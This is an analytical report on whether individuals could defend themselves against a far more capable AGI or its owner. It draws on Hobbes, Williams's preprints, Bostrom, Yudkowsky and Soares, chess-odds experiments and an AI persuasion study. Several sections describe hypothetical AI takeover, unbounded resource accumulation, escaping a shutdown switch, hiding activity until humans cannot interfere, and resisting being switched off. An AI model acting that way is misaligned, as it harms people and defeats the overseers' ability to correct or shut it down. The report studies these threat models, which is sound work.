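# Whether individuals could defend themselves against an AGI with a large problem-solving advantage

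## What is being asked, and what defence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to handle the full range of problems that people handle, at human level or above. Much of the writing on its dangers is about whether humanity as a whole could keep control of such a system. The question here is narrower. Suppose that an AGI, or somebody who commands one, is far better than everyone else at finding plans that work. Could an individual protect their life, property and standing against it? The argument that they could not has six premises, and its core is that individuals have too few resources to resist while the AGI or its owner keeps gaining more. Those who think individuals could defend themselves point to older means of protection, such as locks, laws and alliances, and to the chance that ordinary people will have capable AI of their own.

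Definitions of AGI vary in strength. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* defines it as a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a stronger definition, under which an AGI does every kind of intellectual work much better than people do. The stronger definition settles part of the question in advance, because it makes any AGI superior by definition. Under the weaker one, an AGI might be no better at a given task than the best human specialist, and any edge would have to come from speed, breadth or running many copies at once. It is therefore useful to distinguish AGI from a *problem-solving advantage*, which is how much better, faster or more widely one party finds workable plans than another.

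Williams, in the 2020 preprint *AI Safety and General Collective Intelligence*, treats a problem as a missing path from one concept to another, and problem-solving ability as the volume of "conceptual space" that a mind can cover per unit of time. A narrow AI tool extends its user's volume only narrowly, in the direction its programmer chose. Someone with many such tools still has to find the right one each time, so the human mind remains the bottleneck, whereas an AGI could combine them all in a single process of reasoning. This suggests why a person with excellent software might still fall behind. Williams concedes that nobody has fully implemented this conceptual space, so the advantage can't be calculated this way.

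To get what it wants, a party needs a good plan and the *resources* to carry it out: money, computing power, energy, materials, machines, information and other people's help. A party with a superb plan for seizing a house is not a threat if it has no people or other resources to carry out the plan.

### An AGI with its own ends, and an AGI with an owner

The question has two versions. In one, the AGI pursues its own goals. In the other, it obeys an *owner*, meaning the person or small group whose instructions it carries out, whether or not they legally own it.

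Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare two dangers, misalignment and misuse. An AGI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers intended. The main reason to expect such a system to act against people is the instrumental convergence thesis, associated with Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. It holds that power and resources help with a very wide range of final goals, so systems with quite different aims would all have a reason to gather them. An aligned AGI does what its designers or users want, so the danger comes from what they want. People with a near-monopoly on such a system could take control covertly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. This kind of misuse requires some success at alignment, because people can't use an AGI to carry out a plan if they can't steer it. Better alignment may therefore reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing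 the risk of misuse, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the size of this tradeoff depends on the alignment technique and the setting.

The target faces much the same threat in both versions. Williams holds that centralised control benefits whoever has it, AGI or human. His example is a government that runs the power, transport and financial systems through one AGI. The government could switch off a rebellious region's electricity so that refrigerated food spoils within three days, then stop deliveries, then block payments so that nobody can buy food by other means. He also expects the owner of such an AGI to grow stronger through *resource accumulation*, using its present resources and ability to gain more resources, which then help it gain still more. He asserts that this cycle has no natural physical limit, but offers no data to support this.

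The versions differ in what might restrain the stronger party. A human owner has a body and an address, is subject to the law, and can fear prison. Many owners also want other people to think well of them. An AGI that acts for itself might have no comparable restraints.

### Why the question is about individuals

In this report, an *individual* is a person or household relying on private means, not a state, a large firm or an organised group. A foreign state facing the kind of blockade Williams describes could run its own power stations, ration food and retaliate, whereas a household would have only the supplies it had stored at home.

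Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume, for the sake of argument, an AGI that could dominate all of humanity. A lead that lets one party impose its will on all others is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Individuals would be helpless against any party that had one. But an AGI could be weak enough for any competent government to shut down and still outmatch every private person it dealt with. The claim that individuals could not defend themselves therefore needs weaker assumptions than the claim that humanity could not.

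Hardly anyone today could hold off an army, or even a large company's legal department, with only their own resources. Most people in well-governed countries are still fairly safe, because their protection comes largely from arrangements among many people. A proof that no individual could resist an AGI alone would not show whether those arrangements would keep working.

### Ways of being safe from a stronger party

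*Denial* is defence that makes an attack fail. A lock, for example, can keep out a burglar who wants to get in and has nothing to fear. Whether a defender has enough resources for denial depends on the *offence–defence balance*, which is how much the defender must spend to stop an attack compared with what the attacker spends. This balance varies with the attacker's skill, so a cheap lock that is good value against a passer-by is poor value against a locksmith.

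*Deterrence* leaves an attack possible but makes the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. An alarm linked to the police raises the chance of arrest but doesn't physically keep a burglar out, so it works only if the burglar knows about it, has something to lose and believes that the police will come. People commonly use both locks and deterrents. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man locks his doors at night, and his chests even inside the house, though he knows that there are laws and armed officers to avenge any injury done to him.

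A person can also rely on *evasion*, such as moving away from a violent neighbour or avoiding the neighbour's notice. This fails if the stronger party can easily follow.

Another way is to have a *comparable power*. Somebody in a dispute with a rich opponent may hire a lawyer as good as the opponent's. Unlike a lock, which stops one kind of attack, a good lawyer can answer moves that the client never thought of. When several parties have comparable power, and none can safely attack because the others can check it, there is a *balance of power*. The most obvious candidate for a comparable power against an AGI is another AI system, perhaps an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

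People can also be safe without any defence if the stronger party has no wish to attack. A tenant without a lease may live undisturbed for decades because the landlord is fond of them. Much work on alignment aims at this kind of safety, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that it is not enough. He uses Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can choose it without regard to the interests or opinions of those affected. On this definition, a party can dominate others without ever interfering, just as, in Sparrow's comparison, pets with kind owners are still pets.

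Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AGI would interfere only in people's interests, or only after asking them. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only where those subject to it could resist, as citizens who reject a government's reasons can in the last resort overthrow it. He admits that a machine guaranteed never to *want* to act against people is a hard case for the republican idea of liberty. His argument is weakest here as an argument about safety, because someone who only wants to avoid injury could reasonably prefer a reliably kind master to a hostile equal. But that person would be relying on the master's kindness instead of self-defence, and in the version where the AGI has an owner, it is the owner who would have to be kind.

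We also cannot assume that an AGI would not wish to attack. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that gaining extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than gaining moderate power, and that trying to disempower people has downsides as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI, and that open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, do reward extreme power. Their reply gives individuals particular reason for concern, because overpowering one household would have far smaller downsides for the AGI than overpowering a species.

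### Hobbes's claim of rough equality

The idea that individuals count for something even against stronger people rests on an old assumption that people are roughly equal in ability. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes grants that people differ in strength and wit, but not by enough for one person to claim a benefit that another could not claim as well. Physically, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He argues that people are also roughly equal in mind because prudence is only experience, which people gain equally when they spend equal time and effort on the same things. He makes an exception for science, which he thinks very few people have, and only in a few things.

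This is a claim about the power to kill. Rough equality in that power gives the weak some deterrence but hardly any denial. In Hobbes's natural condition, anyone who plants, builds or holds good land may expect others to join forces and take it. But equality does prevent lasting mastery. Hoekstra, a scholar of Hobbes, argues that the inequalities that exist produce no stable hierarchy, because the stronger remain highly vulnerable to the weaker.

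Risse, in *Dangerous Science*, draws on Hobbes's earlier *Elements of Law* and reads natural equality not as a fact but as a principle that people ought to acknowledge for the sake of peace, since they would otherwise fight without end over who is superior. The difference matters less here than it might seem, because a party that expected to win such a fight quickly would have little reason to acknowledge the principle.

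The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated the assumption in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wrote that no individual is so much more powerful than others that he could subdue them without help for more than a short period, and that even the strongest must sleep. Hart thought this fact showed more plainly than any other why people need a system of mutual restraint, but he stressed that it could have been otherwise. If some people were immensely stronger and needed less rest, they would have much to gain by aggression and little by compromise. Punishment could not restrain them, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. Hart also imagined several strong men, each with followers, keeping an uneasy peace because they risked defeat if they fought. His real example was relations between states, whose vast differences in strength had for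 centuries confined international law to matters that were not vital.

Both of Hobbes's routes might fail against an AGI. Secret contrivance works on people because one blow can kill them and they often fail to see it coming. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that a pistol lets a 100-pound person defeat a stronger opponent, but that an equivalent weapon may be hard to find against AIs that are highly robust or have few vulnerabilities. An AGI need not be confined to one body and could copy its own code, so destroying one machine might achieve nothing.

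It is less certain that the AGI would also foresee plots. Sparrow calls it an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence that such a system could thwart human attempts to limit its power. To learn what a particular person intends to do, the AGI would need access to messages, cameras or purchase records as well as skill at planning. How much access it had would depend on its resources and its owner's.

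When individuals join together for defence, the number they need depends on how they compare with the enemy they fear, as Hobbes says in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*. According to Hendrycks, a coalition works only until one agent is stronger than all the others combined. An AGI could keep shifting this balance by copying itself, since it could add allies as fast as it obtained machines to run them on.

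Hobbes's argument that equal time gives people equal experience applies least well to an AGI. A system that works faster than a brain, or pools what a thousand copies have learned, can gain more than a year's experience in a calendar year. Hobbes also excluded science from his claim that people have roughly equal mental abilities. That exception was small in 1651, but it would cover much of what an AGI does.

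An AGI without a body is still vulnerable, because its software runs on machines that need electricity and sit in particular buildings, though a government can reach these more easily than an individual can. In the version of the question where the AGI has an owner, Hobbes's first route stays partly open, because the owner has to sleep like anyone else and could be attacked, although the AGI would be guarding them.

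### Harm and dispossession

Hobbes's invaders may take the fruit of a man's labour, and they may also take his life or liberty. *Harm* means death, injury or captivity, which is what most people imagine when they hear of an attack by a machine. *Dispossession* means the loss of property, income or a say in common decisions, and a person can lose all of these while remaining alive and unhurt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a similar distinction for humanity as a whole, where a takeover might end in extinction or in the disenfranchisement of everyone.

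The distinction affects what would count as defence. A lock may help against a thief, who has to come and take the silver. It can't protect income that disappears without any attack, because an AGI does the same work for less and the customers leave. Influence can fade in a similar way. Bill Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, describes a feedback in which people's intelligence depends on how large an artificial brain they can afford, and their wealth depends on their intelligence. The most intelligent would come to speak languages that others could never learn, which would exclude most people from social decisions. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum post, argues without reference to wealth that human preferences could cease to matter once people no longer had the power to enforce them, even if the AI were not hostile.

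Losses of this kind are hard to deter, because there may be no single act that a person could threaten to retaliate against. A stronger party that does want something from a person may also prefer dispossessing them to attacking them, because dispossession is likely to provoke less resistance from everyone else.

In *Of Justice*, David Hume had already imagined the extreme case, a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist at all. The creatures would obey people's commands and give up any goods people wanted. As Annette Baier relates in *Hume on Resentment*, Hume refused to call this society because he thought society requires a degree of equality.

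## The argument in six premises

Andy E. Williams, of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi, set out an unusually explicit version of the argument in two preprints posted in April and December 2020. The December preprint, *AI Safety and General Collective Intelligence*, contains the model of conceptual space described earlier and his reasons for thinking that no individual could threaten or reward an AGI into behaving well.

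### Williams's version

People are vulnerable to many kinds of threat, such as fines, public disgrace and prison, because they have bodies and feelings as well as minds. Williams suggests that an AGI might have only a mind, meaning a system for solving problems. The only way to hurt it would be to obstruct its reasoning, so in his account every threat against an AGI amounts to giving it a difficult problem. His example is a threat to switch the AGI off within milliseconds of its starting to reason unsafely, and to delete whatever it had worked out in that time. The AGI would have only those milliseconds to find a way round the switch before it could do anything harmful.

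Williams argues that rewards have a similar weakness, because a reward is dependable only if no other party can work out how to take it away. An AGI far better than people at solving problems might solve any problem a person could set. It could then escape a threat, and another AGI could remove a reward. He concludes that this kind of outside control might not be reliably achievable.

His reasoning has two gaps. First, some problems, such as guessing a long random password, are easy to set but very hard for anyone to solve. Second, an AGI could work out how to stop a threat and still lack the means to do it. For example, it might know which power cable it needed to guard but have nothing to guard it with.

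Williams's account of resources partly fills the second gap. He writes that some inequality exists in nature, but that technology lets its owners store far more of an advantage and consume far more of what it brings. He therefore expects owners to keep accumulating resources without a natural limit.

Williams goes further in the April preprint, *The Case for General Collective Intelligence Rather than Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that without a network of cooperation to protect them, each person would need enough resources to reward the AGI for leaving them alone or to punish it for attacking. He reasons that an AGI could always gain more by taking what everybody has than any one person could offer it, citing a saying that no single bucket of water can be worth all the water in the well. He concludes that an AGI, or an owner who uses one, "cannot be protected against".

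A household that wants to protect only itself needs to make robbing it cost an AGI more than the household's assets are worth, because those assets are all the AGI would gain. Williams's arithmetic about the bucket and the well is right, but the comparison becomes relevant only if a single plan can reach everyone. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way of emptying bank accounts and $10 to use it on each account, and each account holds $1,000. Robbing one customer would lose nearly the whole million. Robbing 10,000 customers would bring in $10 million and cost $1.1 million. At that scale, the cost of finding the method protects nobody, and each customer's only protection is the $10 cost of using it on their account.

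Neither preprint reports an experiment testing these claims. Williams writes that an AGI might have "exponentially greater" problem-solving ability than any individual, but he never measures this. In the December preprint, he calls his main findings "pending experimental confirmation". In a later paper, he was still proposing ways to test his wider theory, through simulations, historical case studies and network analysis. His proposed remedy, a platform to combine many people into one far more capable problem-solver, does not yet exist. His work is useful as a statement of the argument but gives little evidence for it.

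### The premises

The argument does not depend on Williams's model of the mind. Its general form is this:

1. An AGI has a large problem-solving advantage over any individual.
2. This advantage outweighs the resources that people start with.
3. The advantage brings the AGI or its owner further resources, which widen the gap.
4. No individual can make an attack or a dispossession cost more than it gains, and nothing else holds the AGI or its owner back.
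5. No individual has a defence that works despite the gap, whether a cheap technique or an AI of their own.
6. Individuals cannot pool enough to change this.

Therefore, individuals cannot defend themselves against the AGI or its owner.

Premise 2 is that an AGI's better plans would more than make up for starting with less. It matters most when the AGI starts out poor. A new AGI acting for itself might own nothing, while even a modest household has some savings, a home and the right to call the police. The premise is much easier to accept if the AGI belongs to a rich company, because the company starts with more than the household.

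Premise 4 combines a claim about deterrence with a claim about everything else that might restrain the stronger party, such as law, trade, reputation or conscience. Williams considers two restraints other than deterrence. The first is to train an AGI to believe so strongly that harming people is wrong that it refuses to do it. He thinks this is unsafe because whoever trained it would be a central party with their own interests. The second is to keep the AGI away from all critical functions, which he compares to letting it cut only with plastic scissors. He expects people to relax or ignore such rules because of competition and inconvenience. Both objections give reasons why restraint might not last, but neither shows that it is impossible.

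Premise 5 covers every way of making an attack fail, including hiding from it or having comparable power, such as an AI that could counter each of the attacker's moves.

### Which conclusions need which premises

The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if all six premises are. Premises 1, 2 and 3 describe the gap between the two sides and are the main reasons for believing the other three. Premises 4, 5 and 6 rule out deterring an attack, making it fail and joining with others against it. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion without contradiction. A householder may be poorer and less cunning than a burglar and still own a door that the burglar can't open. Evidence that an AGI would be very clever or very rich therefore doesn't settle whether people could defend themselves.

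Premise 5 alone shows that a lone individual could not make an attack fail. Together with the claim about deterrence in premise 4, it shows that a lone individual would have no defence. Premise 6 extends this to individuals who act together.

The rest of premise 4, that nothing else restrains the AGI or its owner, supports a different conclusion, that people would be in danger. Someone can be safe without defending themselves if a kind owner leaves them alone. Law is a mixed case because it protects people who do nothing, but only while enough others uphold it.

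Premises 2 and 3 can each partly make up for the other being false. If better plans make up for fewer resources straight away, the AGI outmatches the individual from the start, even if it never gains anything more, though in that case people might still have time to improve their defences. If better plans don't make up for fewer resources at first, but the AGI keeps gaining resources, the individual is safe only for a while. The argument loses its main support only if both premises are false.

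### Unreliable defence and impossible defence

Williams claims in the December preprint that safety is not reliably achievable, and in the April preprint that protection is impossible. These claims are very different. Defence is impossible if everything the individual could do has close to zero chance of holding against an attack. It is unreliable if the chance always falls short of the standard the individual needs, which might be 99%. Most locks are unreliable in this sense, but people still have good reason to fit them.

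His reasoning supports at most the claim about reliability. If an AGI *might* solve any problem a person sets it, nobody can count on any particular problem to stop it. It does not follow that the AGI would solve every such problem, or solve it in time.

An unreliable deterrent can still work. Suppose an owner would gain $10,000 by using an AGI to rob a household, but there is a 10% chance that the police trace the robbery, recover the money and impose a fine of $150,000. On average the owner would gain $9,000 and lose $15,000. An owner who cared only about money would therefore leave the household alone, even though the police would fail to trace nine such robberies out of ten. This calculation assumes that the owner knows about the risk and can't use the AGI to remove it.

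Unreliability is a bigger problem for defences that work by blocking an attack, because the attacker can try again. A defence that holds 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of holding through 50 independent attempts. If the AGI loses nothing when an attempt fails, and the household can't improve its defences between attempts, an unreliable defence will almost certainly fail eventually. But the AGI may give up long before 50 attempts if each failure loses it a machine or alerts the neighbours.

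### How large the advantage has to be

The argument requires a threshold, a size of advantage beyond which an individual's defences stop working. A small advantage would not be enough, because people who are slightly cleverer than their neighbours don't take their neighbours' houses, and locks are still useful against a slightly better burglar.

That threshold depends on the gap between the two sides, not on the AGI's ability alone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy research institute IAPS, makes this point about US-China rivalry over artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that reaching a fixed level of capability a week early would not bring supremacy, and that a country whose AI stayed nearly as good as its rival's would be unlikely to lose its standing. The threshold also rises as defenders improve. According to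 *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Even an enormous advantage does not always decide a conflict. Mateusz points out in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the United States failed to achieve its political aims by war in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was more powerful than its opponents by every measure. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met attempts at contact with violence. He admits that industrial countries had little to gain by landing there. The islanders may therefore be safe more because of other people's restraint than because of their own weapons.

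All of these cases concern groups, and overpowering a single person takes a much smaller advantage. American forces could not secure the government they wanted in Afghanistan, but an individual Afghan they had found and surrounded had little chance of fighting them off. Hiding was more likely to work, and some wanted men hid for years.

The threshold also depends on the kind of attack. An AGI might be able to trick most people into giving up a password long before it could break into their homes, because it could commit fraud with messages alone but would need a machine or an accomplice to enter a house. Premise 2 could therefore be true of fraud while it is still false of burglary.

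Premise 2 can be tested only if a "large" advantage is defined independently of who wins. If "large" meant "enough to win", the premise would be true by definition. A fair test would first measure problem-solving ability, for example by speed or by success at set tasks, and then check whether the abler side wins when the other side has more resources.

### Two claims about humanity as a whole

Two better-known arguments concern humanity as a whole. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead "sufficient to enable" a party "to achieve complete world domination". That party could establish what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He compares humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves.

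World domination requires an extraordinary lead. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion led by KatjaGrace (2014), participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that the team could target a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what it needed. Christiano answered that stealing would work only if the team was better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's property by force.

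Even before it builds an AGI, the billion-dollar team has 10,000 times as much money as a household worth $100,000.

Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that, to dominate the world, the leading party would also have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation. It could destroy its opponents' weapons, kill the leaders who would order their use, or shelter its own population well enough to survive the attack. An individual has no nuclear weapons to deter it with. Pimpale also thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if AI improves over months or years instead of days, because several projects might then advance at a similar pace. That might keep the projects from dominating one another, but it would not by itself close the gap between any of them and an individual.

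Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. Early in the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, some senior officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union first, but President Eisenhower balked at how many people would die. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For instance, most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. If Bostrom is right, premise 4's claim that nothing else holds the stronger party back is more plausible for an AGI that acts for itself than for a human who owns one.

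A lead could also be decisive economically, without any use of force. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post accompanying a report from the research organisation RAND, adapts Bostrom's concept to the question of whether an early lead in AGI would compound or erode. This idea is the closest to premise 3, and it concerns dispossession more than physical harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger of the two claims about humanity in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that humanity as a whole would lose to a superintelligence built with current methods. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, they use the thesis of that name to explain why they expect such a system to act against people even if it bore them no ill will. Whatever its goals, it would want more resources, fewer rivals and no risk of being switched off. They expect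 it to build its own supply chains and factories, and then to make sure that humanity could not interfere by attacking those factories or building a competing AI. Until humanity could no longer interfere, the system would have reason to hide its activities.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people, but they don't expect a race to build superintelligence to produce one that does. They also don't think a balance among several superintelligences would help, because systems that had already agreed to divide the available resources among themselves would not want to share them with newcomers.

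The claim that a lone individual could not resist an AGI is easier to defend than either of these claims about humanity, because an AGI could outmatch any single person and still be no match for humanity as a whole. Critics of those claims can point to nuclear arsenals, rival AI projects, or an AGI's need for factories that people run. These may be good reasons to doubt that an AGI could take over the world, but they don't give a household any means of its own to resist an AGI that tried to take its savings.

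Premise 6 loses much of this benefit. If people could pool their resources without limit, all of humanity could act together, and the premise would be about as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. Defenders of the argument have to show either that an AGI could beat everyone at once or that people would fail to join forces in time. If they drop the premise, they can conclude only that a person acting alone could not resist, which is already true of a person facing an army.

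It is also harder to see why an AGI would attack one individual. The superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe moves against humanity because humanity could shut it down, bomb its factories or create a rival. A household can do none of these things, so an AGI would need some other reason to single it out, such as wanting the land under the house. The household could still be harmed along with everyone else.

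## How far better problem-solving makes up for fewer resources

Premise 1 is that an AGI would be far better than any individual at finding workable plans, and premise 2 is that this would make up for starting with fewer resources. Chess provides a way to measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources. A strong player may *give odds* to a weaker one, which means starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. The difference in their ratings measures the gap in skill, and the missing pieces measure the gap in resources.

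Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player 400 points behind would therefore score about one point in eleven games. Masters are rated around 2200, and the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated about 2850.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes an experiment from 2023 in which the blogger, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, played the chess engine Stockfish 14, whose rating he put at 3549. With all the pieces on the board, the formula gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, he won about half. Without a rook, Stockfish beat him about 20 times in a row before he managed a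 draw, and he needed some 30 more games to get his first win.

By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each side starts with 39 points. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal had 39 points to its 30. His main tactic was to exchange pieces of equal value. Once both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, he had 27 points to 18, so his lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

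The extra rook was far less useful to titotal than the two extra bishops, although it counts for only one point less. A rook starts in a corner and is most useful late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back much of the material. The material that helped titotal was what he could use before then. A household whose savings are all in a pension it can't touch for ten years has a similar problem.

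Weak players also benefit less from an extra piece. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who is rated about 2400 and breaks even when he starts without a knight against students rated around 1800, so the knight is worth about 600 rating points to them. Kaufman puts its value at about 1,000 points for an international master and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. This gives premise 2 some support, because people who are much worse at planning will waste part of any head start. For example, a householder who can't tell a good lawyer from a bad one will get less protection from the same legal budget than someone who can.

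### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish looks for moves that work against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses to the best reply, so its search gives little basis for preferring a trap that most people would fall into. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have built versions, including LeelaQueenOdds and LeelaPieceOdds, for games against people in which the engine starts with fewer pieces. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than finding the best moves, and that the engine often has to give up even more material to create a chance of winning.

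*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how much the chess engine Leela gains by modelling its opponent as fallible. Leela chooses its moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations. With ordinary search at queen odds, it won 23% of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 100 positions per move, and 35% when it examined 800. At 20,000 positions it fell back to 25%, because it had started to play as if facing an equal. Joshi's method explores the opponent's replies normally for only the first *N* visits. After that, it picks each reply with probability *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of those visits the reply received. This lets the engine search its own moves deeply while still assuming shallow play from the opponent. With this method, it won 58% of games at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. Against people online, the change raised its rating by about 150 points.

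Within a few years, chess engines got much better at beating strong players despite starting without a knight. Gwern's *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2020 report that Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the engine Leela lost only two of 18 games to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same handicap. The other results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

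| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

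The Jerusalem games are the most useful of these, because the players had plenty of time and were playing for prize money. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 people at once. Nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy, by the chess site Lichess's measure, and some people lost with over 90%. A poster in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explains that an extra rook is much less comfortable than an extra queen because a player with an extra queen can lose a piece by accident and still be well ahead. With an extra rook, the same accident leaves the game nearly level against a far stronger player.

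Human players did much better against Leela when they had more time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones, a gap of nearly 600 points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a rough rule that each point of material is worth about 70 rating points, so the longer games helped the human players almost as much as an extra queen would have. A defence that only slows an attacker down could therefore be worth more than it appears, provided the defender uses the time to think.

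In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Even after the organisers added a second per move, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day, and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds engines had helped him. A person facing an AGI might not get that much practice, since the first loss could cost them their life savings.

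Players in that challenge also found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, though a draw didn't help them win the prize. For a household defending itself against an AGI, a draw is a success because the household only needs to keep what it has. In Jerusalem, the players won only five of the 31 rook games but avoided defeat in 13.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) covers a much larger set of casual games, sorted by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating. The fourteen handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks, and in Gillen's experience Leela overcomes its disadvantage more often than not. But Gillen thinks the data overstate Leela's strength, and guesses that two effects inflate its estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing go on playing.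 Many also copy Leela's speed and so play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign too readily because the games don't count towards their rating.

Even so, the change since titotal's experiment is very large. He was rated about 1100 and nearly always beat Stockfish when it played without a queen. By late 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a person needed to be close to international master strength, about 2400, to break even with Leela at the same handicap in blitz. The clock accounts for some of the difference, and much of the rest comes from training the engine to exploit human errors, which has little to do with playing better chess in general. Leela learned from a model of how people play on average, and Gillen points out that it could in principle study one player's past games and predict that person's mistakes. An AGI with access to somebody's messages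 could try something similar.

At every handicap in these games, a skilled enough player can beat Leela, and with a large enough handicap almost anybody can. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, won after about nine attempts with Leela missing both knights and both bishops. Once a few more pieces were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger.

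### What the chessboard leaves out

titotal draws the lesson that at some level of disadvantage a task becomes too difficult for any intelligence. He was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had concluded that the details of the fight didn't matter. titotal's reply is that the amateur can win with an extra queen. He thinks that a rogue AI might face far worse odds than a missing queen if people caught it early, with the world's armed forces against it while it still relied on them for electricity.

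He also lists features of the real world that favour the more intelligent side: secret information, many more possible strategies, new technology, and the chance of defections and betrayal. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and nobody can invent a new piece. A reader of his post objected that an AGI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their advantage.

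Chess players also take turns, whereas an AGI could make many moves before a person noticed the first. In all these games the person starts with more material, an advantage that a household facing an AGI with a wealthy owner would not have. Chess therefore tests premise 2 only under the conditions hardest for the AGI, and even then the side representing the AGI sometimes wins without one of its rooks.

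An AGI that was good at persuasion could also gain resources it didn't start with by getting people to help it, whereas a chess player can't persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides.

### Persuasion as a measured advantage

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at persuasion than people who are skilled at it, using four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

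| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared uncoached and coached debaters with the AI in separate experiments. The AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after, but the debaters' own improvement was too small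 to rule out chance. No individual debater or lay person in the experiments had an estimated effect clearly above the AI's.

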